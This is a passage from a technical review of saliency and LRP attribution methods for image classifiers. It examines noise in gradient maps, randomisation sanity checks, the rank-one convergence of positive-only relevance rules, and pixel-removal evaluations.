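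This work supports a narrower claim than people often suggest when they cite it to explain why saliency maps are noisy. The analysis holds for networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also compares gradients at different inputs, so it concerns continuity rather than speckle within one map, which a network with a single input cannot have. The formula 1/2ᴸ applies to two inputs that share only a quarter of their neurons, whereas two nearly identical photographs share far more. If two photographs are similar enough, their gradients are exactly the same, so averaging over copies of an image with very little added noise has almost no effect, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out.

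### Noise that survives training

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a residual network, on ten classes of photographs. The copies started from different random weights and ended with similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%. For every test image, Woerl and colleagues computed the average of the 30 gradient maps and the standard deviation of each pixel around that average, then divided the overall size of the average map by the overall size of the deviations. This signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the part of the map that differed between networks was about 70% larger than the part they had in common. Across three architectures and two datasets, the ratio for gradients ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

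They also trained small networks on pictures of clothing to see what affects the ratio. More layers lowered it, and more filters per layer raised it. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it considerably. But the abrupt switching of ReLUs cannot be the whole cause, because the results were much the same when Woerl and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of VGG19 with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. With softplus, the gradient could jump only at the max-pooling layers.

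The random starting weights were also only part of the cause. Networks that started from the same weights still differed, because training presented the images in a random order. Fixing the starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83.

These figures describe differences between networks, and each of the 30 maps could be accurate about its own network. The results for LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of the image, provide some evidence for this. LIME never runs a backward pass, but its ratio was also below 1 in every case, from 0.61 to just under 1.00. Some of the variation probably comes from LIME's random sampling, but much of the rest likely comes from networks learning to rely on different features.

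DeepLIFT, which like LRP redistributes a quantity backward through the network, scored between 0.45 and 0.98, better than the gradient but in most cases not by much. Woerl and colleagues did not test LRP itself, so their study does not show whether LRP maps vary less.

Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging to researchers who want to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. Averaging does not help someone explain a particular classifier's decision, because that classifier's peculiarities are part of what needs explaining.

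### The contribution of pooling layers

Some of the speckle in gradient maps appears regardless of what the network has learned. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) split gradient maps into coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) patterns. The maps contained more fine detail than those from methods that only alter the input and observe the output. In ResNet50, the amount of fine detail rose at each max-pooling layer.

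Max-pooling adds noise because backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the neuron that had the largest value in its block and zero to the others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the block, and when Muzellec and colleagues used it in place of max-pooling, the gradient had much less fine detail. They saw a similar rise in fine detail at the max-pooling layers of an untrained ResNet50, so this part of the noise comes from the architecture and not from the training data. They also found that striding, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, contributes to the noise.

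Muzellec and colleagues call these patterns artefacts and propose filtering them out. To check how much information the filter removes, they predicted how the output would respond to changes in the image, first using the full gradient and then using the gradient without its fine detail. The prediction errors were nearly the same. Replacing the gradient with zeros or random numbers made the errors much larger, so the test could detect a loss of information.

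This is good evidence that the fine detail matters little for typical changes to an image, but it does not show that the network ignores that detail. The gradient correctly shows that a tiny change to the most active neuron in a max-pooling block has an effect, while the same change to any other neuron in the block has none. If someone altered an image using only the fine patterns that the filter removes, the full gradient would correctly predict a change in the score, but the filtered gradient would predict none.

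Montavon and colleagues report that a large stride or noisy filters in the first layer can also spoil LRP heatmaps. As a remedy, they shift the image by a few pixels in several directions, compute a map each time, shift the maps back and average them.

### Is the speckle false?

Kim and colleagues offer an alternative to the explanations based on jumps. They suggest that a network's ReLUs pass irrelevant features on toward the output instead of filtering them out. The gradient then travels back along the same open paths and reaches unimportant pixels. Small values at irrelevant places in the upper layers can grow as backpropagation multiplies them by each layer's weights.

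In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a patch of 10 by 10 random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, and covering the corner barely changed the network's accuracy. Yet the saliency maps had nonzero values there, even in the inner 8 by 8 pixels, where the first layer's filters covered only random pixels. They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", but add that this need not apply to all noise.

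The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A nonzero gradient on the patch means that changing the patch slightly would change the class score slightly. Training does little to remove such a response if it is too weak to cause errors. The map then correctly shows the network's sensitivity to the patch, and it misleads only if it is read as showing which pixels carry information about the class.

A second experiment supports their explanation better. In 100 correctly classified images, Kim and colleagues blocked intermediate-layer activations either on the object or in the background. Blocking the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class much more than blocking the background did. Yet the layers seemed to respond to both about equally often, though the researchers judged this by eye, without counting. If so, a pixel can have an open path to the output without contributing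 much to the decision.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every neuron whose activation times its gradient falls below a threshold. In a ReLU network without biases, the activation times the ordinary gradient is also the neuron's relevance under LRP-0. RectGrad thus cleans up the gradient by keeping only the paths that score high enough on a quantity very close to relevance.

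Defenders of the gradient reply that the speckle describes a real weakness of the network. It is possible to change a classifier's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the gradient shows how. Suppose an image has 150,528 input values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), each between 0 and 1, and that every derivative is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative raises the class score by

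150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

as long as the gradient stays about the same. A random change of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.016, because the effects of the individual pixels mostly cancel. The speckle can therefore look irrelevant in a test with random changes and still decide the outcome when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

If the speckle reflects this weakness, it should fade in networks that don't have it. Adversarial training, which includes images altered to fool the network, can make a network more robust. Kim and colleagues cite three reports that adversarially trained networks have much cleaner saliency maps than ordinary ones. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on images with added random noise further sharpened the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. In both cases the same method produced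 cleaner maps from different weights, so at least part of the noise must have come from the original network. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' proposal, since a robust network may have learned to filter out weak features.

More recently, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) also attributed much of the noise to the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, they trace it to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by explaining a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the network, and they call the resulting loss of faithfulness an "explanation gap". However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes features the network has learned or comes from the method's limitations.

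### Why relevance scores stay within bounds

LRP can produce steadier maps than the gradient from the same noisy network, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) explains part of the reason. Both methods multiply together one matrix per layer. For the gradient, the entries are slopes, which depend directly on the weights. If every layer doubles the signal it passes back, ten layers multiply it by 1,024. For LRP-αβ, the entries are shares, and the shares that a neuron passes on always add up to 1, however large the weights are.

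Binder and colleagues start the propagation with a relevance of 1 instead of the class score f, so the results are fractions of the score. They derive the following limits on the difference between the highest and lowest possible score in a ReLU network with n layers, where ‖W‖ measures the size of a layer's weights:

| Method | Limit on the range of scores |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ |
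| LRP-αβ with β > 0 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ |
| LRP-αβ with β = 0 (positive-only) | 1 |

The last row follows from the positive-only rule, which divides a total of 1 into shares that are never negative, so each share lies between 0 and 1.

With β above 0, negative shares allow the scores to grow. If β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 can pass on 2 and −1. One layer further down, the 2 can become 4 and −2, and the −1 can become −2 and 1. The positive scores then add up to 5 and the negative ones to −4, while the total is still 1. For ten layers, the limit in the table is 786,432, which does not depend on the weights but is far too loose to guarantee a steady map.

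These limits matter when someone averages maps over m randomly altered copies of an image. For both methods, the expected error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many copies halve it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the range of the scores. If the range is 1, about 185 copies are enough to bring the error for one pixel below 0.1 with 95% certainty, but the same guarantee takes about 18,500 copies if the range is 10.

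The guarantee is weak even for the positive-only rule. In a map of 50,000 pixels, the average share is 0.00002, so an error of 0.1 would be much larger than almost every score. Reducing the error to the size of the average share would require billions of copies. Experiments are therefore needed to show any practical advantage.

Binder and colleagues therefore compared the methods on 1,000 photographs and three modern classifiers. For each photograph, they made two sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies altered with noise or colour changes, averaged the maps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance was 69 to 78,000 times as large for squared gradients as for LRP-αβ. Most of that gap came from a difference in scale. After they rescaled all the averages to the same overall size, the distance for squared gradients was 2.1 to 5.1 times that for the positive-only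 rule and 0.9 to 2.2 times that for LRP-αβ with β = 1. On Swin-V2, an image transformer, the averages for LRP-γ were about two to three times as far apart as those for squared gradients.

The positive-only rule still has a modest advantage, but not every LRP rule shares it. LRP's independence from the weights is also partly a matter of definition. In a network without biases, doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the gradient and the class score f. LRP scores don't change in this analysis because LRP starts from 1. If it started from f, as it usually does, its scores would double too. In a supplement to the version they presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, Binder and colleagues add that faithfulness declines when β is too high or γ is too low, so using LRP does not by itself guarantee a good map.

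A steady map is not necessarily faithful, and Binder and colleagues decline to call any method superior in general. The independence from the weights that limits the noise might also make a map insensitive to what the network has learned.

### Choosing how much of the noise to keep

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a map's steadiness as the user's choice. It describes both gradients and LRP-αβ as outcomes of a two-player game on the network's connections. A user who wants a map that is robust to input noise can add risk aversion to the game, which modifies the backward rule, but nothing in the network determines how much risk aversion is right.

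Most of the noise and jumps in a plain gradient map come from the network, since changing the weights changes the speckle even when the method stays the same, and the slopes of a ReLU network do jump. Gradient×input makes the jumps worse by moving whole shares of the score when only the slope has changed. The positive-only rule is smoother because it drops the negative contributions that nearly cancel the positive ones. LRP's advocates can therefore claim better continuity for that rule and its close relatives, but that doesn't show that the gradient misrepresents the network. Someone testing whether a classifier is easy to fool would want to see the jumps that the positive-only rule smooths away.

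## Do relevance maps depend on the whole network?

A map can be steady because the rule that produces it leaves out part of the network. The extreme case is an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no classifier or training data, so its output cannot explain why a network chose a class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found that some looked strikingly similar.

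The positive-only rule may have the same problem, because the limits on its scores do not depend on the weights. A classifier's upper layers turn shapes and textures into a decision between classes. If those layers barely affect a map, the map may look clean but explain little about the decision.

### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this, now usually called the randomisation test. The tester starts with a trained network and its map for an image, replaces the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and computes the map again. The tester then does the same for each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remain. If a map depends on the learned weights, it should change along the way. In a second version, the tester randomises only one layer.

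Adebayo and colleagues measured the change in several ways, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. SSIM compares two images patch by patch and is 1 when they are identical.

They tested Inception v3, a large photograph classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The plain gradient's maps changed as the weights did. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces much cleaner pictures, stayed the same however many layers were random. Part of that result came from a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, guided backpropagation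 still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer.

In the gradient×input and integrated gradients maps, the bird in the photograph was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of it visible. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. LRP-0 equals gradient×input in a ReLU network, so its maps should behave in the same way. Their signs should depend on the upper layers, but someone who looks only at the outline would not notice that the network no longer works.

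Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the class of a new image. Its gradient maps for new images differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken its maps for sensible explanations.

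### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary backward pass, except that at every ReLU it also sets negative values from the layer above to zero. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this change makes the method partly reconstruct its input.

Their proof concerns a network with one layer of random filters, each applied to a small patch of the image. A filter responds to a patch if its weights match the patch more than they oppose it. The filters that respond therefore resemble the patch slightly and otherwise differ from it in random ways. Guided backpropagation adds these filters using only positive coefficients, so the random differences cancel and the resemblance accumulates. The sum is roughly a copy of the patch, and the copies of all the patches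 together form the image. The plain gradient adds the same filters with both positive and negative coefficients, so the resemblance cancels too. This leaves random noise, which is the correct explanation for a network with random weights.

Small filters need few copies to cancel the noise. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about 1,000 filters would bring the error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks. The argument does not apply directly to trained networks, but a trained VGG-16 behaved much as the theory predicts. For a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for the highest-scoring class as for randomly chosen classes, whereas the saliency map changed greatly with the class.

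Guided backpropagation is not a version of LRP and does not conserve the class score, but both it and the positive-only rule discard negative quantities at every layer. Sixt and colleagues found that the two methods have similar defects for different reasons.

### Averages of averages

Under the positive-only rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, these shares directly give its pattern, which is how its relevance is distributed over the pixels. A neuron in the second layer divides its relevance among first-layer neurons, so its pattern is a weighted average of theirs. A third-layer neuron's pattern is an average of those averages. Repeated averaging makes patterns more alike, so the patterns of neurons high up in the network may hardly differ.

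Sixt and colleagues state this in terms of matrices. They collect the shares between two layers in a matrix Z, with one column for each upper neuron. If v holds the class score in the position of the class to be explained and zeros elsewhere, the map is

R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

"When Explanations Lie" proves that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of factors grows. All columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of one column, so multiplying it by any vector v gives a multiple of that column. The vector v and the matrices of the last layers can then change the size of the scores but not their pattern.

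They also illustrate the proof geometrically, drawing the columns of the first matrix as arrows. No column has a negative entry, so the arrows all lie in the same quadrant and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old ones, which must lie inside the cone. The new cone is narrower, and further multiplications shrink it towards a single line.

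A network with two neurons in every layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that in each layer the first neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. The matrix is the same each time:

Z = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6]

The two output neurons stand for two classes, each with a score of 1.

| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
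|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) |
| 10 | (0.6667, 0.3333) | (0.6666, 0.3334) |

After one layer, the maps for the two classes still peak at different neurons. After ten, they are the same to three decimal places. If the classes had scores of 12 and 3, the maps would be about (8, 4) and (2, 1), which become the same once each is divided by its largest value. Every row of the table adds up to the class score, so checking the total would not reveal that the maps no longer distinguish the classes.

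Negative shares can prevent the maps for different classes from converging. If a signed rule such as LRP-0 split each neuron's relevance into shares of 1.5 and −0.5, with the larger share going to the neuron directly below, the maps after three layers would be (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5). Each map still adds up to 1, but the two maps are further apart. The scores have also grown in magnitude, and this growth makes signed rules noisy.

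The theorem holds only if the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. For non-negative columns, a right angle means that two neurons draw on entirely different inputs. The speed of convergence also depends on how much the neurons' inputs overlap. If the first neuron's shares were 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%, and the second neuron's were the reverse, the two maps in a 16-layer network would keep 72% of their initial difference. Convolutional layers are an intermediate case, because neurons in distant parts of the image share no pixels at first. Convergence begins locally and spreads as the filters overlap. We therefore cannot tell from the theorem alone how bad the problem is in a real classifier.

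### What happens in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested whether relevance maps depend on the whole network, using a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 200 images from the validation set.

The first test compared maps for two classes from the same trained network. For one photograph, the positive-only rule on VGG-16 produced maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that differed by 0.000371 after both were scaled to run from 0 to 1. Across the whole set, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

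The randomisation test divided the methods into the same two groups. On VGG-16, one group's maps hardly changed even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer could make the class score negative, which sometimes reversed the sign of a positive-only map. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

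In their third measurement, they traced where the information disappears. They chose a layer, replaced its relevance with two unrelated sets of random numbers, and propagated each set down to the input. At every layer, they computed the cosine between the two results, which is 1 if the results have the same pattern. They used five pairs for each image, which gave 1,000 paths. For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the cosine rose to at least 0.99. In the small network, the median cosine for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, so even six layers were enough to make the two patterns almost identical.

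Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are still about 8 degrees apart and differ by about 14% of their length. At a cosine of 0.999999, they differ by about 0.1%, which is too little to see in a heatmap.

Deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution were among the methods that failed, although their maps had stayed correct when Kindermans and colleagues added a drawing of a cat to every input. A method can therefore do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed for removing noise from gradient maps, also failed.

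LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative shares, so the theorem does not cover it, but it also converged. In simulations with random matrices, Sixt and colleagues found that the products kept converging until the negative entries had considerable weight, so they also tried α = 5 and β = 4. This version converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, and negative weights at each layer turn some of one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

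Sixt and colleagues also suggest why users had not noticed the defect. There is no correct map to compare with, so users could blame the network for an odd explanation, and most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object. The defect may do little harm in some applications. One study used the positive-only rule to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where Sixt and colleagues think local, low-level features are sufficient. Other researchers had already reported that LRP maps were insensitive to the class, but explained it differently.

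### The reply: how much should a map change?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped introduce LRP, defend it against the randomisation test. They start with two tests that give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do worse than the gradient under randomisation, but clearly better in a test that blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the class's probability falls. The 2022 version of their paper describes this comparison, which used 1,000 photographs and three networks.

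Their first objection concerns the similarity measure. Part of the SSIM for two patches A and B is the ratio

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the ratio is close to zero, the best possible result in this test. A program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would pass with top marks.

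Noise also improves the result of a method that does contain information. Suppose a patch has variance 1 before and after randomisation, with a covariance of 0.6. Without the small constant, the ratio is 1.2/2 = 0.6. If we add independent noise of variance 1 to both patches, the covariance stays at 0.6, but the variances double and the ratio falls to 1.2/4 = 0.3. The noisier method seems twice as sensitive to the weights, although its informative part has changed by the same amount. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so the test favours them.

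The other objection is that the lower layers still affect the output when the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, no layer above can respond to it either, trained or random. A faithful map should give that part a low score in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised everything above layer 12 and repeated this with five sets of random weights. Each time, a lake's surface and an area of grass remained irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the details of a face remained visible.

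Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important. Suppose every neuron in one group is at least ten times as active as any neuron in another group of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. This limit rises to 25% if the weaker group has 100 times as many neurons as the stronger one.

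Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, a residual network, randomising one layer left the scores of the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with their original values, because the signal could bypass that layer. The LRP map barely changed. When Binder and colleagues separated the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the rest, the skip-connection part stayed practically the same while the rest changed strongly. A nearly unchanged map is therefore correct here, and a method could score better on the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful.

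Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights. They would use the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, but not to rank methods. They argue convincingly against using the gradient's lower SSIM to rank it above LRP.

This argument is a much weaker answer to Sixt and colleagues. Noise can make two maps look less alike than they should, so it cannot explain why two maps look identical. The comparison of the cat and the spaniel involves no random weights, so the point about what survives randomisation does not apply to it directly. If that point were extended to say that both classes draw on the same strongly active neurons, it would explain some overlap between their maps, but not a near-perfect match. The convergence of the matrix product does explain such a match, and the cosine measurement with random vectors supports this explanation.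 In their 2025 analysis of the range of LRP scores, Binder and colleagues themselves say that LRP has low sensitivity to the randomisation test because its limits do not depend on the weights.

### Later versions of the test

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the test's outcome also depends on the task. They built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew which object a correct map should highlight. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

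Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Their "smooth" version of the test averages each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers cannot keep passing the same strong signals to the top. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse with the averaging, while the positive-only rule hardly changed. This confirms that noise had improved the gradient's results, but the effect was modest. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the difference between the methods must have had another cause.

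Hedström and colleagues' "efficient" version of the test measures how disordered each map is instead of comparing two maps. It uses the entropy of the map's scores, which is low if most scores fall into a few narrow ranges and high if they spread evenly over many. The test records how much this entropy rises when all the network's weights are randomised. They compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Even with fully random weights, no method produced maps as disordered as random numbers.

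Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, randomising from the deepest layers and comparing absolute scores. Absolute scores hide changes of sign, which for gradient×input were the clearest indication that the weights had changed.

### Different rules in different layers

A common partial remedy is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the top layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. The signed rule at the top lets the class affect the relevance before the averaging starts.

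Sixt and colleagues tested this combination with LRP-0 at the top and α = 1 or 2 below. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mostly in how bright each region was. The fine structure within each region stayed the same because the convolutional layers still converged locally. Such a map can show that a class depends more on the left side of the picture than on the right, but its details are much the same for every class.

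The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has a single fully connected layer, and the averaging layer before it sends the same relevance pattern to every position in the last convolutional layers. These layers divide the image into only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters cover nearly the whole image and the convergence becomes global. The same combination can therefore work reasonably well on one network and fail on another.

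In their own experiment on VGG-16, Binder and colleagues used a recipe with more signed shares. It applies LRP-0 to the fully connected layers and LRP-γ to the convolutional ones, with γ decreasing layer by layer from 1 to 0.01. The rank-one theorem does not cover this recipe, and Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-γ. Since LRP-γ approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, large values would probably bring the problem back.

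*EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the choice by optimising LRP with an evolutionary search. Any such search needs a measure of success, and Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method to score well on randomisation tests may simply select noisier maps.

### Contrasting one class with the others

The other family of repairs compares classes explicitly. The contrastive version of LRP that separated the zebra from the elephant computes a positive-only map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes. It divides each map by its total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive values.

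Sixt and colleagues object that this does not prevent the convergence, so the result is only the small difference between two nearly identical maps. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the maps after ten layers gives about (0.0001, −0.0001) for class 1 and the reverse for class 2. Scaled up for display, these differences highlight a different input for each class, so they do contain information. But the heatmap doesn't show how small they were. A reader might assume that the zebra's stripes account for most of the score, when they account for a tiny part of the relevance that the rule distributed.

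A related method, for a rule similar to the positive-only rule, applies the contrast in the last layer. It subtracts the shares that the rule would give if that layer's weights had the opposite sign, which introduces negative relevance there. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they expect the effect to fade in networks with more fully connected layers.

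Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a gradient×input map for every class and compare the maps pixel by pixel. They keep a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero. When they randomised any layer of VGG-19, the map became almost blank, largely because with random weights each of the 1,000 classes is equally likely to keep a given pixel, so the chosen class keeps about one in a thousand. In a trained network, the chosen class has a much higher score than the others, and enough of the map remains to be useful.

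Gupta and Arora report that competition also helps LRP pass the tests. However, it could not help a positive-only map that had fully converged, because the maps for all classes would then be the same pattern multiplied by different class scores. The class with the highest score would have the largest value at every pixel, so competition would leave its map unchanged. The map would still not show what distinguishes that class from the runner-up.

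In 2025, researchers continued to look for contrast between classes, mostly outside LRP. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that Grad-CAM and similar methods give almost complementary maps for the two most likely classes if they explain the softmax probability instead of the class score. *CASE* (2025) directly checks for contrast by counting how many of the highest-ranked pixels two classes share for the same image. It also removes from a class's map the gradient components shared with classes that the network often confuses with it. In its experiments, the resulting maps were more class-specific than those from alternative methods and about equally faithful in most settings.

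### Which versions of LRP are affected

The criticism that relevance maps don't depend on the whole network is strongest against the positive-only rule when it is used throughout a network, and against deep Taylor decomposition, which relies on that rule. A theorem predicts the defect, and three different measurements found it in trained classifiers. The positive-only rule also has the best claim to continuity. Both properties arise because averaging non-negative shares smooths out differences between classes as well as abrupt changes between similar images.

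LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 has the same defect in practice. How well combinations of rules avoid it depends on the architecture, so users should check each network. One way is to compute a second map for an unrelated class, which takes only one more backward pass. If the two heatmaps look the same, neither shows why the network scored one class above the other. This check doesn't work for a network with a single output, such as one that only scores a scan for disease, even though its later layers may have just as little influence on the map.

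LRP-0 is not affected, and neither is LRP-ε as long as ε is negligible. But in ReLU networks these rules have the same noise and jumps as gradient×input. Someone who wants a smoother map that also responds to the class has to rely on the mixed versions, and no comparable theorem establishes whether those are affected.

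## Which maps find the image regions the network used?

A map that responds to the class and the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers usually check for this with the removal test, also called pixel-flipping. If the network relied on the inputs that a map ranks highest, deleting them should make the class score fall quickly.

Bach and colleagues had used this test on black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They rank the regions of an image by their scores in the map, replace them one at a time from the top, and run the network after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of steps, the result for one image is the average fall in the score:

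(1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), with k running from 0 to L

They average this over all the images and call it the area over the perturbation curve. A larger area means the map ranked the important regions first. Other researchers measure the area under the curve of the remaining score, where a smaller area is better.

The test uses only the order of a map's scores, not their sizes, so it can't distinguish maps that rank the inputs the same way. The network for max(x₁, x₂) outputs 3 at (3, 2). If a map ranks x₁ first, the tester sets x₁ to zero and then x₂, and the output falls to 2 and then to 0. The total falls after zero, one and two steps are 0, 1 and 3, which average 1.33. If a map ranks x₂ first, the output is still 3 after the first step, so the average is only 1. The positive-only map (1, 2) of the two-neuron network therefore gets the lower score, while the gradient (1, 0),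 gradient×input (3, 0) and the positive-only map (2, 1) all get 1.33.

### Three collections of photographs

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with saliency maps and with deconvolution, an older method that carries a signal backward and discards its negative values at every ReLU. They used two existing classifiers. They tested one, trained to recognise scenes from MIT Places, on 5,040 images from that collection and 5,040 from SUN397, another set of scenes. They tested the other, trained on ImageNet, on 5,040 ImageNet photographs. At each step they replaced every pixel in a 9 by 9 region with random values, and after 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the influence of chance.

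LRP had the largest area on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. The saliency maps did worse than a random order of regions on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, at least in the first steps, with the same classifier. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's training on MIT Places, since its gradients may be unreliable on SUN397 images, which come from a different source. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

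They also used the file size of the heatmaps to measure disorder, since images with a lot of random detail compress poorly. On SUN397, JPEG files averaged 25 KB for saliency maps, 20 KB for deconvolution and 14 KB for LRP. The LRP maps therefore had less noise, but this isn't evidence that they were more faithful, because a blank map would compress even better.

All five authors had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test does not favour their method, because it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by importance and does not use conservation. They also used the original paper's LRP settings without tuning them. They add that, if anything, the choice of classifiers put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because a score of zero does not mean "undecided" in a network with many classes.

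The argument about conservation is sound, but the test is better at judging whether a map finds the regions a prediction depended on than whether it describes the network's response to small changes. Samek and colleagues themselves point out that a gradient describes a change in one particular direction, whereas the test replaces whole regions in arbitrary ways. A saliency map can therefore describe the response to small changes correctly and still do badly on the test. For readers who want to know which regions the prediction depended on, a poor result is a reason to doubt the map.

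It is less clear how much of LRP's lead came from redistribution. Samek and colleagues tried LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, and LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε with a negligible ε is equivalent to gradient×input, which they did not test. Their saliency maps discarded the gradient's sign and did not multiply by the input, which may explain part of LRP's lead. Binder and colleagues remark in their 2025 preprint on averaged maps that gradient×input is often notably more faithful than the squared gradient.

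### Damage from the deletion itself

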